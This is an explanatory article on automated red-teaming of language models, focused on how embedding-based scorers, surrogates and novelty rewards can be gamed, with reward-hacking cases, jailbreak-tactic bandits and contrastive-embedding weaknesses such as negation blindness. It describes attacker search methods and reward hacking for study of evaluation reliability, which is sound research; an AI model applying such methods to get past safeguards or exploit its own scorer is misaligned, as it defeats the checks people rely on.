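# When automated red-teamers exploit quirks of the embedding model that scores them

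## What is automated red-teaming, and why would an embedding model score it?

Automated red-teaming is the use of software to search for inputs that make an AI model misbehave. Red-teaming is older than language models, and involves people playing the adversary to try to break a system before a real adversary does. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, defines the AI version as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". At first people did most of this by hand. Anthropic released 38,961 handwritten attacks with *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). By then Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, had already used one language model to write attacks on another, and much of the field followed. Feffer, Qian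 and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 190 of them automated.

An automated red-teaming search needs a measure of success that a program can compute. Some systems get this measure from a text-embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers so that related texts get similar lists. The search then keeps whatever raises the measure. If the embedding model gives high scores to harmless texts, the search may accumulate them, and its operators may report them as dangerous.

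### The loop

Suppose a bakery runs a chatbot that answers customers' questions and must never reveal the recipe for its speciality, harbour cake. Researchers sometimes use red-teaming goals as mild as extracting that recipe. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) includes goals such as getting a model to urge daily exercise on a user who never asked about it.

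Testing the chatbot takes an attacker, which generates the test inputs, a target, which is the chatbot itself, and a scorer, which rates each attempt. They run in a circle:

1. The attacker proposes an input, perhaps a friendly question about how the cake gets its colour.
2. The target replies.
3. The scorer rates the attempt, usually by turning the reply into a number.
4. The attacker updates, using that number to decide what to try next.

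The first three steps are enough to find failures. Perez and colleagues had their attacker write half a million questions for a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, and a classifier flagged 18,444 of the replies (3.7%) as offensive. With the fourth step, the attacker searches for failures instead of just sampling questions. When they trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, which shifts a model towards outputs that earn a high score, the flagged share rose above 40%. The questions also became less varied, with 78% of them containing the same word.

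An attacker can also adapt without retraining, by reading the reply and writing a better input. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) uses both methods. OpenAI trained the attacker by reinforcement learning against a collection of defending models, and the trained attacker works towards a goal by sending a prompt, reading the response and trying again.

People are too slow to score every reply. At one minute per reply, half a million replies would occupy one full-time reader for about four years, and the attacker would have to wait for each rating before it could update. Even contests among human attackers produce too many attempts for people to score. NIST describes one in which some 400 participants made more than 250,000 attempts. The sets of replies that experts label tend to hold a few hundred items, so an automatic scorer has to rate the rest.

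### Four kinds of scorer

The simplest scorer counts an attempt as a success unless the reply opens with "I'm sorry" or a similar stock phrase. If the chatbot tells a customer the opening hours, this rule records that it leaked its recipe. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) describes a real case in which a researcher's prompt asked for an advertisement urging children to eat laundry detergent. The model warned parents to keep detergent away from children, and the rule recorded a success because the warning contained no stock refusal. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) compared a keyword rule with the majority verdict of three experts on 100 replies. The rule agreed with the experts 62% of the time and counted 53.2% of the failed attempts as successes.

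A classifier trained on examples that people have labelled judges new replies better than string matching does. One widely used classifier comes from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful behaviours. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that the classifier agreed with experts on 78.3% of 200 replies, against 56.0% for string matching. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, measured 88.3% for the same classifier on a different set of 400. The ten-point gap is a reason not to rely on any single accuracy figure. Coverage is also a problem. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, point out that most content-safety datasets hold few if any examples of newer concerns such as data theft by AI agents.

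A language-model judge needs no training data. The designer shows a general-purpose model the request and the reply and asks whether the reply fulfils the request. In the comparison on 100 replies, a GPT-4 judge agreed with the experts 92% of the time and wrongly counted only 4.8% of failures as successes. Judges improve further when the designer breaks the question up. The best of the six evaluators that Mu tested splits each request into weighted sub-questions and scores the reply on each. But the verdict can depend heavily on which model is the judge. When Davis and colleagues changed only the judge and kept its instructions fixed, the reported success rate of one attack method went from 6% to 88%. Judges also become unreliable when the attack, the target or the data changes, according to *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026).

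The remaining option is to compare the reply with a reference answer, a stored example of a harmful reply. For the bakery, this would be the recipe or a plausible imitation. Embeddings give the scorer a way to measure how similar the two texts are, even when they share few words.

### Embeddings and cosine similarity

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text so that texts it treats as related lie close together. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (Baidya, 2026) describes how the model produces this list. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a list of numbers for each token that also depends on the tokens around it. It then combines these lists into one for the whole text, often by averaging them. The result typically has a few hundred to a few thousand entries, and one can picture it as an arrow in a space with that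 many dimensions.

Cosine similarity compares two such arrows. It is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the entries pair by pair and adds the products. The bottom multiplies the lengths of the arrows. A value of 1 means the arrows point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at a right angle.

Suppose embeddings had only two dimensions. The reference answer, the harbour cake recipe, has the embedding (4, 3), and a reply that gives the recipe in other words has the embedding (3, 4). Multiplying the matching coordinates and adding the results gives 4×3 + 3×4 = 24. Each embedding has length 5, since 4² + 3² = 25, so the cosine similarity is 24/(5×5) = 0.96. Doubling the reply's embedding to (6, 8) would leave the similarity at 0.96, because cosine similarity depends only on direction.

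The embedding model determines which texts count as alike. Baidya stresses that a model's notion of similarity depends on what its makers trained it to do, usually by showing it pairs of texts that belong together. A model that places paraphrases close together may not place a question close to its correct answer. The calculation also doesn't include a check for whether the bakery's secret has leaked.

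### Why designers choose them anyway

As early as 2019, *Say What I Want* rewarded an attacker with the cosine similarity between a dialogue model's output and the output the researchers wanted. Mohammedalamen, Roice and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of score in *A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs* because they see problems with the alternatives. String matching fails because two sentences can mean the same thing and share few words. Language-model judges, they argue, aren't guaranteed to be reliable against adversarial inputs.

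Embedding models are also attractive because they can be small and inexpensive to run. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes a medical reference system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar that runs an embedding model of 300 million parameters on the user's own device. In document search, that model came fairly close to a commercial one in the cloud (a weighted precision of 0.619 against 0.682). The judges that Padmakumar and colleagues used had between 8 billion and 235 billion parameters. However, the commercial embedding model in Baidya's comparison took roughly seven to fourteen times as long per query as the open ones, and each call cost money.

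The most interesting advantage of cosine similarity is that it gives a graded score. Early in a search against a well-defended target, every attempt may fail. A yes-or-no scorer then gives them all zero, and the attacker has no basis for choosing among them. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) examines this problem in a common form of reinforcement learning that samples a group of replies, eight in its experiments, and learns from the differences between their rewards. If all eight get the same reward, the group provides no learning signal. An embedding scorer would give eight failed attempts on the bakery slightly different scores, say from 0.31 to 0.42, and the attacker could build on the highest-scoring one.

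Language-model judges can also give graded scores. Beutel and colleagues used the probability that their judge answered "yes" as the reward. In *Omni-Perception Policy Optimization for Multimodal Emotion Reasoning*, Han, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to read emotions from video and sound. They preferred embedding similarity partly because they found language-model judgments too coarse.

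This assumes that a reply scoring 0.42 is closer to a leak than one scoring 0.31, when it may only be closer to the topic of cake. Mohammedalamen and colleagues concede that a graded score could leave the attacker stuck on replies that are close to the reference answer but get no closer.

### A leaking target and a mistaken scorer

A designer picks a threshold to turn cosines into verdicts. Mohammedalamen and colleagues use 0.7. The table applies that threshold to four invented replies from the bakery's chatbot, again with (4, 3) as the reference answer.

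| Reply | Embedding | Cosine | Real leak? | Counted as a success? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The recipe in other words | (3, 4) | 0.96 | Yes | Yes |
| A long refusal, full of talk about butter and ovens | (5, 0) | 0.80 | No | Yes |
| The recipe told as a rhyme | (0, 5) | 0.60 | Yes | No |
| The shop's opening hours | (−3, 4) | 0.00 | No | No |

The target misbehaves when it gives the recipe, whether in plain words or as a rhyme. The scorer makes a mistake when it counts the chatty refusal as a success or misses the rhyme. The bakery should fix its chatbot in the first case and its scorer in the second, but a log that records only "success" or "failure" doesn't show which one failed. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by using *s* for the true criterion of success and *J* for the judge that stands in for it. Red-teamers want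 to learn about *s* but observe only the output of *J*.

The criterion itself can also be bad. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, misbehaviour is defined as any reply containing the word "hibiscus". A scorer could apply that definition perfectly and still measure nothing of interest. For the bakery, someone has to decide whether naming one secret ingredient counts as a leak before judging whether the scorer is right.

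Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts, or of tested behaviours, that a scorer counts as successful. These two rates can differ greatly. If each attempt at some goal has a 1% chance of success, the ASR per attempt is 1%, but Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that 392 attempts would have a 98% chance of at least one success. OpenAI reports both kinds of figure for GPT‑Red. In one test, GPT‑Red succeeded at least once in 84% of the scenarios, while in another, OpenAI averaged over every attempt.

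Precision is the share of attempts counted as successes that really are successes. In the table, the ASR and the true rate of leaks are both two out of four, because one false success and one missed leak cancel out. The precision is only one half. So an ASR can be exactly right even when half the attempts it counts as successes are not, which is a problem for anyone who has to use those attempts to repair the chatbot.

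Precision is lowest when real successes are rare. Suppose 1,000 attempts on the bakery produce 20 leaks, and the scorer has the same error rates as the GPT-4 judge above, which missed 13.2% of real successes and wrongly counted 4.8% of failures as successes. It would catch about 17 leaks and add about 47 false ones. The measured ASR would be 6.4% instead of 2%, and precision would be about 27%.

### Proxies and reward hacking

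The cosine score is a proxy, a measurable substitute for what one cares about. Here that is harm, or in the bakery's case the loss of the recipe. An artifact is a feature of a text that raises the proxy score without making the text more harmful, such as the mentions of butter and ovens in the chatty refusal. Reward hacking means raising the proxy score in ways that do not serve the goal it stands for.

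In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal account of reward hacking, in which optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) traces it to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become unreliable once someone optimises hard for it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) applies the term to any system that improves its measured objective by exploiting omissions or artifacts. This definition doesn't require bad intent, so an attacker that merely keeps its highest-scoring inputs can meet it.

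*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) defines reward hacking more strictly, counting only behaviour that raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. An attacker that switched from obtaining real leaks to collecting chatty refusals would qualify. An attacker that had never obtained a leak would have no true reward to lose, so it would not qualify even if it handed the bakery a thousand refusals marked as successes. The broader definition fits red-teaming better, because the bakery would be misled in both cases.

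## Where in the search does the embedding score act?

In the bakery example, the embedding score determines whether a reply counts as a leak. Designers also use embeddings elsewhere in the loop, where they can help predict which input is worth trying next, keep an attack similar to an example, make it differ from earlier attacks, or serve as input to a classifier.

The effect of an error in the embedding score depends on how the search uses the score. If the score decides whether an attack succeeded, an error can record a harmless reply as a success. An error wastes attempts when the score is only used to predict what to try next, but a separate scorer still judges the replies.

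### The harm reward

The reward rule that Mohammedalamen and colleagues adopted comes from Chen, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *When LLM Meets DRL*. It embeds two texts, the target's reply $u$ and a reference answer $\hat u$ to the same question. The reference answers come from a model without safety training. The reward is

$$r=\cos(\phi(u),\phi(\hat u))$$

where $\phi$ turns a text into its embedding. During training, the attacker stops working on a question once the reward passes 0.7, or after five steps.

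Chen and colleagues wanted a score that checks whether the reply answers the question. A harmfulness detector doesn't check this, so it can flag a reply that says something harmful about a different crime from the one in the question. They reason that a reply very similar to the reference must answer the question, because the reference does. The bakery's chatty refusal, which has a cosine of 0.80, is a counterexample. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the opposite error, in which the target answers the question in its own way and scores poorly.

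These errors reach the published results only if the same score is also used for the final evaluation. Chen and colleagues use the cosine in training because it takes little compute, then ask GPT-4 whether each test reply answers the question. A false success in training may teach the attacker something useless, but GPT-4 can still reject the result. Mohammedalamen and colleagues use the cosine for training and also, combined with a check for refusal words, for their reported attack success rate. They concede that some of their reference answers may be refusals, in which case another refusal would earn the highest reward.

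### The surrogate

Every attempt requires a reply from the target, which can be slow and expensive. A surrogate is a cheap model that predicts which attempts will succeed, so that the search can try the promising ones first. Embeddings determine which untried inputs the surrogate treats as similar to those with known results.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization*, embed the inputs in a large pool of possible questions. A separate classifier scores the target's replies from −1 to 1, and anything above 0 counts as offensive. Their surrogate is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the score of an untried input $u$ from the scores of its neighbours:

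$$\mathbb{E}[f(u)]=\mu+\Sigma(u,\hat U)\,\Sigma(\hat U,\hat U)^{-1}(\hat y-\mu)$$

Here $\hat U$ stands for the inputs already tried, $\hat y$ for their scores, and $\mu$ for the score expected before seeing any scores. $\Sigma$ measures how strongly the scores of two inputs are expected to correlate, and it shrinks as their embeddings move apart.

Suppose a typical question to the bakery's chatbot scores −0.5, and the only one tried so far, about the cake's colour, scored 0.8. With a single result, the formula reduces to $\mu+\rho(\hat y-\mu)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the new question and the one already tried. A question about the icing, with a correlation of 0.9, has a predicted score of −0.5 + 0.9 × 1.3 = 0.67. A question about delivery times, with a correlation of 0.1, has a predicted score of −0.37.

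Now suppose the embedding model also places a question about the colour of the shop's front door close to the first one. The surrogate predicts 0.67 again, so the search tries the question. The reply is harmless, the classifier gives it a low score, and the predictions for similar questions fall. The error has wasted one attempt. The opposite error is harder to correct, because the search may never try a dangerous question that the embedding model places among harmless ones.

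Lee and colleagues choose inputs by combining the prediction with its uncertainty and subtracting a penalty for word overlap with earlier successes. A version that also edits the inputs found more than three times as many failures as the baselines on one pool, with a limit of 20,000 queries against one dialogue model.

Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, use a surrogate to choose among combinations of texts. They start from 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 tactics for getting past a target's safeguards, which earlier researchers had collected. An instruction to the attacker combines a request with one or more tactics. With two tactics there are over eight trillion possible instructions. An earlier method, WildTeaming, chose combinations at random. The new system, in its simplest version, chooses as follows:

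1. It draws 500 random pairs of a request and a tactic, and embeds the two texts separately. Each embedding has 768 entries, which a compression method reduces to 10, so a pair becomes a list $x$ of 20 numbers.
2. A small neural network with 2,201 weights predicts the pair's chance of success, $f(x)$. The system then draws a score at random from a normal distribution around that prediction, $\hat r\sim\mathcal N(f(x),\sigma^2(x))$. The spread $\sigma^2(x)$ is larger where the network has less experience.
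3. The attacker turns the pair with the highest score into an attack, and the target replies.
4. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier, labels the attempt a success or a failure, and the network updates.

An algorithm of this kind is called a bandit, after slot machines with unknown payouts. The system never reuses a pair that has succeeded, so it has to carry each success over to other pairs through their embeddings. Zymet and colleagues call the bandit "subtle" when it keeps exploring and "aggressive" when it quickly concentrates on what has worked. They report the following ASRs per attempt, over 10,000 attempts each:

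| Target | Random combination | Subtle bandit | Aggressive bandit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 25.2% | 36.3% | 56.7% |
| Llama-3-70B | 8.8% | 15.5% | 45.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.3% | 24.7% | 55.8% |

The bandit's results depended on the encoder, the model that produces the embeddings. When Zymet and colleagues replaced their contrastively trained encoder with BERT, an older language model trained to fill in missing words, the aggressive bandit learned more slowly against Mistral-7B and reached a lower ASR. This happened with both methods they used to get an embedding from BERT. They suggest that contrastive training groups texts by topic, so the bandit can apply one success to many related texts. This is plausible, but they tested it on only one target. The two encoders also differ in more than contrastive training, since their usual one, all-mpnet-base-v2, builds on a newer language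 model than BERT.

Under the aggressive setting, the successful attacks also became more alike. Against Mistral-7B, their average cosine similarity rose from 0.258 among the first 500 successes to 0.417 at the end of the run. Under the subtle setting, it stayed between 0.26 and 0.29. The rise was much smaller against Llama-3-70B, from 0.340 to a peak of 0.373, and most of it later disappeared. Zymet and colleagues think the aggressive bandit concentrates on the target's real weaknesses. It could also be concentrating on texts that Llama Guard 2 misclassifies, and similarity would likely grow in either case.

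A test with a different judge gives some reassurance. On 400 behaviours from HarmBench, with that benchmark's own classifier as judge, the trained bandit succeeded on 100% against Mistral-7B and 93.4% against Llama-3-70B. But the bandit had up to 150 attempts at each behaviour, and one false positive among them would count as a success. The comparison also left out random combination, so it doesn't show how much the bandit contributed.

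### The anchor

An attacker that gets rewards only for success tends to find one trick and repeat it. Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI counter this by giving their attacker many different goals, each with a simple example attack. The examples seldom work as they stand, but they vary a lot, so attacks that stay close to them should vary too. The system therefore embeds the example and the new attack, and rewards the cosine $c$ between them after passing it through an S-shaped curve:

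$$R_{\text{few-shot}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(c-0.75)}}$$

A cosine of 0.75 earns 0.50, a cosine of 0.95 earns 0.88, and an exact copy earns 0.92.

The attacker's total reward is a product:

$$R=R_{\text{success}}\times R_{\text{few-shot}}\times R_{\text{div}}\times R_{\text{len}}$$

A language-model judge supplies the success term, together with a moderation filter in some experiments. The other terms reward diversity and penalise length. The anchor applies only to the first attack on each goal. Because the terms multiply, an attack with a success term of zero gets no reward however close it is to the example, but closeness can outweigh a difference in success. Suppose an original attack has a success score of 0.8 and a cosine of 0.75, which contributes a factor of 0.50, and a near-copy has a success score of 0.5 and a cosine of 0.95, which contributes a factor of 0.88. With everything else equal,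 the original's reward is 0.8 × 0.50 = 0.40 and the near-copy's is 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.44.

An embedding error here would favour attacks that share the example's wording over attacks that pursue the same goal in a new way. Beutel and colleagues saw some of this copying in their tests of prompt injection, where the attacker hides instructions in material the target reads, such as a web page. Attackers trained with the anchor but no diversity term mostly repeated the same attack, which was close to the example. But on a second task, making the target break its safety policies, the anchor increased diversity more than the goal-specific judge did, though with only one training run per configuration.

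### The novelty reward

A novelty reward pushes each attack away from earlier ones. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, embed the attacks themselves and not the replies. For a new attack $x$ and the set $X$ of all attacks so far, the reward is

$$B_{\cos}(x)=-\sum_{x'\in X}\cos(\phi(x),\phi(x'))$$

The paper prints this with squared lengths in the denominator, which gives an ordinary cosine when every embedding has length 1.

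Hong and colleagues add this term, and a similar one for word overlap, to a toxicity classifier's score for the target's reply. Each novelty term has the same weight as the toxicity score. Because the terms are added rather than multiplied, novelty can make up for failure. In a simplified version, the reward is the toxicity score minus the attack's average embedding similarity to past attacks. A familiar attack with a toxicity score of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.8 gets a reward of 0.1. A new one with a toxicity score of 0.3 and a similarity of 0.1 gets 0.2, even though it draws a less toxic reply. Hong and colleagues warn that the weights need tuning to prevent this. In their main experiments, novelty rewards didn't reduce the share of toxic replies, and sometimes increased it.

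If the embedding model places two wordings of the same trick far apart, the attacker earns a reward for rewording. Beutel and colleagues reimplemented the method and found that its attacks looked fairly uniform to a human reader, even though they scored as diverse on their embedding measure. This judgement needs some caution because they were comparing the method with their own system.

Their own diversity term compares the newest attack $p_T$ with the most similar earlier one on the same goal:

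$$R_{\text{div}}=1-\max_{t<T}\cos(\phi_{\text{style}}(p_t),\phi_{\text{style}}(p_T))$$

They get $\phi_{\text{style}}$ by removing the part of each embedding that lies along the embeddings of the example attacks, which they take to represent the goals. Suppose the goal direction is (1, 0), and two attacks have the embeddings (4, 3) and (−4, 3). Their cosine is −0.28, so they look very different. Removing the goal direction turns both into (0, 3), with a cosine of 1, so the second attack earns no diversity reward for differing only in its goal.

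Beutel and colleagues also found that an attacker could easily increase its diversity by adding arbitrary text. They introduced the length penalty, which can halve the reward, partly for this reason.

A novelty reward can also apply to the target's replies. Hong and colleagues tested an earlier method that computes this reward using the target's own embeddings. The attacker found nearly identical questions that drew varied replies, so it earned its reward without exploring new attacks.

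### Classifiers built on embeddings

A designer who has labelled examples can replace the reference answer with a classifier that takes embeddings as its input. The simplest kind multiplies each entry of the reply's embedding by a weight, adds the results, and counts a success if the total exceeds a threshold $b$:

$$w\cdot\phi(u)>b$$

With weights of (1, 2) and a threshold of 8, the bakery's classifier gets all four responses right, whereas the cosine with the reference answer got two wrong. The reworded recipe, at (3, 4), scores 11, and the rhyme, at (0, 5), scores 10. The chatty refusal and the opening hours both score 5.

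But it can use only the distinctions that the embeddings contain. If the embedding model also placed some refusals at (3, 4), no choice of weights could separate them from the leak, and they would all count as successes. The toxicity classifiers in Hong and colleagues' experiments don't have this particular limit, because they are whole language models trained on labelled examples. Training can change how they represent a text as well as the boundary between toxic and non-toxic.

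In their image experiments, Lee and colleagues used a scorer close to this design, the safety filter that comes with the image generator Stable Diffusion. The filter compares an image's embedding with stored embeddings of unwanted concepts, and blocks the image if its cosine similarity to any concept exceeds that concept's threshold. A harmless image whose embedding is too close to a stored one would count as a failure of the generator.

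### False successes and misdirected searches

When a harm reward or an embedding-based classifier determines whether an attempt finally counts as a success, its errors enter the findings as false successes. Errors in a surrogate, an anchor or a novelty reward mainly misdirect the search. They waste attempts and may leave real failures undiscovered, but a separate scorer still determines whether each attempt counts as a success.

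Misdirection can still increase the number of false successes, because a surrogate learns to predict the judge's verdicts, including the wrong ones. The aggressive bandit's successes against Llama-3-70B were concentrated in medical and health topics. If Llama Guard 2 were too strict about such topics, the bandit would receive the same reward for false successes as for real failures, and would search for more false successes. A better encoder would help it find them faster.

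Beutel and colleagues warn that an attacker can succeed by finding weaknesses in the grader instead of the target, and call this an open problem. On their safety-policy task, they rewarded attackers with the average score from a moderation filter and a goal-specific judge. The filter counted 79% to 89% of the attacks as successes, but the judge counted only 3% to 15%, because the attackers had largely ignored their goals and optimised for the filter. The replies may still have broken the safety policy, but they weren't what the attackers were supposed to find.

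Novelty rewards may lead the search to replies that the toxicity classifier misjudges, because they spread the search more widely. Hong and colleagues' attacker found 196 prompts that drew replies labeled toxic from Llama 2, a model with extensive safety training. The paper's main text shows four of the replies, all of which begin by thanking the user. One wrongly tells the user that becoming a doctor isn't feasible because the user is a language model, and the classifier gave it a 94% probability of being toxic. Another, rated 88%, claims that a Chinese cook has no personal life, which some readers might find demeaning. Four examples are too few to establish how many of the 196 were mistakes.

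The researchers also asked 16 people to provoke toxic replies from the same model. In 100 attempts, none got a reply that the classifier rated above 50%. Hong and colleagues take this as a sign of how much automated red-teaming can find. The result may also reflect a difference in the task, since the people were trying to elicit toxicity, while the attacker needed only a high classifier score.

### Which encoders use contrastive training

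Contrastive training pulls the embeddings of paired texts together and pushes those of unpaired texts apart. Several, but not all, of these systems rely on it.

| System | Role of the embedding | Encoder | Contrastive training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Harm reward | bge-large-en-v1.5 | Yes, but see below |
| Lee and colleagues, text | Surrogate | Sentence-BERT type | Unclear |
| Zymet and colleagues | Surrogate | all-mpnet-base-v2 | Yes |
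| Beutel and colleagues | Anchor and novelty | text-embedding-ada-002 | Yes |
| Hong and colleagues | Novelty of attacks | Sentence-BERT type | Unclear |
| Earlier method tested by Hong and colleagues | Variety of replies | The target itself | No |
| Stable Diffusion's filter | Classifier | CLIP | Yes, on images and captions |

Lee et al. and Hong et al. both cite Sentence-BERT when describing their encoders. That doesn't settle the question, because the Sentence-BERT family includes models trained in different ways.

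Chen and colleagues describe their encoder inconsistently. In describing their method, they say it is XLM-RoBERTa, which was originally trained to fill in missing words, but in their experiments they list bge-large-en-v1.5 as the default. When they replaced the default with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a smaller model that, like the default, was trained contrastively, the success rate as judged by GPT-4 changed little.

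## What does a contrastive embedding model treat as similar?

Contrastive training produced most of the encoders in that table, including the one behind Chen and colleagues' harm reward. The paired texts used in training might be a question and its answer, or two passages from the same article. The encoder can rely on any feature that distinguishes paired texts from unpaired ones, and in most training data, topic and wording are enough. It matters much less whether a text affirms or denies something, is true, or could be used by a reader.

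### The contrastive loss

Training adjusts the encoder to reduce a number called the loss. The usual contrastive loss is known as InfoNCE. Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, use a form that comes to this for a single text:

$$\ell=-\log\frac{e^{f(x)\cdot f(x^+)/\tau}}{e^{f(x)\cdot f(x^+)/\tau}+\sum_{i=1}^{m}e^{f(x)\cdot f(x_i^-)/\tau}}$$

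- $x$ is the text, $x^+$ is its partner, and $x_1^-,\dots,x_m^-$ are $m$ texts that it isn't paired with.
- $f$ is the encoder. It scales every embedding to length 1, so the product $f(x)\cdot f(x^+)$ is simply the cosine similarity of the two texts.
- $\tau$ is the temperature, a positive number. The smaller it is, the more a small difference in cosine counts.
- $e$ is about 2.718, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm.

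The fraction is the partner's share of a total to which every text contributes. If the partner's cosine is far above the others, its share is close to 1 and the loss is close to 0. Training averages this loss over many texts.

The unpaired texts usually come from the other pairs in the same batch, the handful of examples that the encoder processes together. Suppose a batch holds three questions and their answers, and the encoder currently gives these cosines, with the true pairs on the diagonal:

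| | "Yeast gives off gas in the dough" | "The ferry docks at noon" | "Black won in forty moves" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What makes bread rise?" | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| "When does the ferry dock?" | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| "Who won the chess game?" | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

With a temperature of 0.1, each cosine is multiplied by ten before it goes into the exponent. For the bread question, the partner's share is

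$$\frac{e^8}{e^8+e^3+e^1}=\frac{2981}{2981+20+3}=0.992$$

and the loss is −log 0.992, or about 0.008. The same steps give a share of 0.976 and a loss of 0.025 for the ferry question, and a share of 0.876 and a loss of 0.133 for the chess question. The average loss is 0.055.

An encoder could get this far by matching topics alone. Its loss would be the same if the answer about yeast were false, because the loss is computed from the given pairs regardless of whether the answers are true.

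If the batch also contained a fourth answer, "Yeast gives off no gas in the dough", and its cosine with the bread question were also 0.8, the partner's share would fall to 0.498 and the loss on that question would rise to 0.70, about ninety times what it was. Robinson and colleagues show that the loss pushes each unpaired text away in proportion to that text's share of the total. The ferry answer barely moves because its share in the original batch is only 0.7%, while the contradiction is pushed much harder because its share is 50%. The loss therefore strongly trains the encoder to learn the difference that "no" makes, but only if batches contain such contradictions, and batches of randomly chosen pairs seldom do.

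### Topic as a shortcut

Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, worked out what the loss favours when the number of unpaired texts is very large. After subtracting $\log m$, which would otherwise grow without limit, they proved that the average loss approaches

$$-\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)\cdot f(x^+)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\log\mathbb{E}_{x^-}\,e^{f(x)\cdot f(x^-)/\tau}\Big]$$

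where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average. The first term is smallest when every text has exactly the same embedding as its partner, a property they call alignment. The second is smallest when the embeddings spread evenly over all possible directions, which they call uniformity. In their experiments on images and text, encoders that did well on both measures also tended to do well on later tasks.

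A perfectly aligned encoder ignores whatever differs between paired texts. If the training pairs include two passages from one article, and the second disputes a claim in the first, the encoder has to ignore the dispute. Uniformity spreads texts apart, but it doesn't necessarily preserve such details, because an encoder can spread texts evenly by topic and discard everything else.

Robinson and colleagues proved a version of this. They say an encoder suppresses a feature if its embeddings have the same distribution whatever value the feature takes. They assume that a text or image has several independent features, each varied enough to fill the whole space of directions by itself. Under that assumption, for any one feature, an encoder that suppresses it and another that distinguishes it can both reach the lowest possible loss. Real topics aren't spread so evenly, and stance often has only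 two or three values. But the argument that an encoder can ignore stance without raising its loss requires only topic to be this varied, because an encoder that represented only topic would already be aligned and uniform.

They also tested the idea on artificial images, each with one of ten colours, ten shapes and ten textures. Across 33 encoders, those with a lower loss tended to make fewer errors in recognising colour but more in recognising shape and texture. The encoders used colour as a shortcut, a simple feature that works well in training and crowds out others. This qualifies Wang and Isola's finding, because a lower loss helps only with tasks that depend on the features the encoder kept.

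Conversely, a second theorem shows that if a text, its partner and all the unpaired texts share some feature, any encoder with the lowest loss suppresses that feature. For example, a batch in which every text is about yeast would teach an encoder to ignore yeast. The makers of an encoder can therefore control what it learns by choosing its training texts, but they may lose one feature by training for another.

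In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) further trained all-mpnet-base-v2, the encoder that Zymet and colleagues used in their surrogate, on a different choice of texts. For each of 31,000 sentences, they had a language model write negated versions and hedged ones, such as "I will probably go to school" for "I will go to school". They trained the encoder to treat the hedged versions as partners of the original sentence and the negated versions as unpaired texts.

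In NevIR, one of the tests, each item has two queries and two documents that differ by a negation. An encoder passes an item if it ranks the documents correctly for both queries, and guessing would pass 25% of the time. The original encoder passed 8.1% and the retrained one 40.6%. After retraining, the average score on ordinary search tasks fell from 43.1 to 35.8, and clustering also got worse.

The original weakness has another likely cause besides the contrastive loss. Truong and colleagues attribute it to the more general practice of learning a word's meaning from the words around it, which places opposites close together because they occur in similar sentences. Earlier researchers had also found BERT insensitive to negation, although its original training wasn't contrastive.

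### A sentence and its negation

In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) measured how close encoders place a sentence to its negation. The sentences came from a standard collection of pairs that people had rated for similarity. On a scale from 0 to 1, a rating of 0 means the two sentences are about different topics, 0.6 means they are roughly equivalent but differ in something important, and 1 means they are completely equivalent. A program negated the first sentence of each pair, turning "The horse is white" into "The horse is not white".

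Cao sorted the pairs into five groups by their human rating. Within each group, he compared the first sentence's cosine with its partner and its cosine with its own negation. He averaged the results over eight general-purpose encoders:

| Human rating of the pair | Which was closer to the first sentence? |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | Its negation, in 99.27% of cases |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | Mostly its negation |
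| 0.4 to 0.6 | Mostly its negation |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | Its negation, in 51.57% of cases |
| 0.8 to 1 | The other sentence, in 77.25% of cases |

The first row is the most striking but the least worrying, because its pairs have little in common. A sentence and its negation share a topic and nearly every word, so many people would also call the negation more similar. The last row matters more because its pairs say almost the same thing, yet in nearly a quarter of cases the encoders placed them no closer together than the sentence and its negation. Cao concludes that encoders treat a negated sentence as roughly similar to the original, since the two kinds of cosine overlap most in the fourth group.

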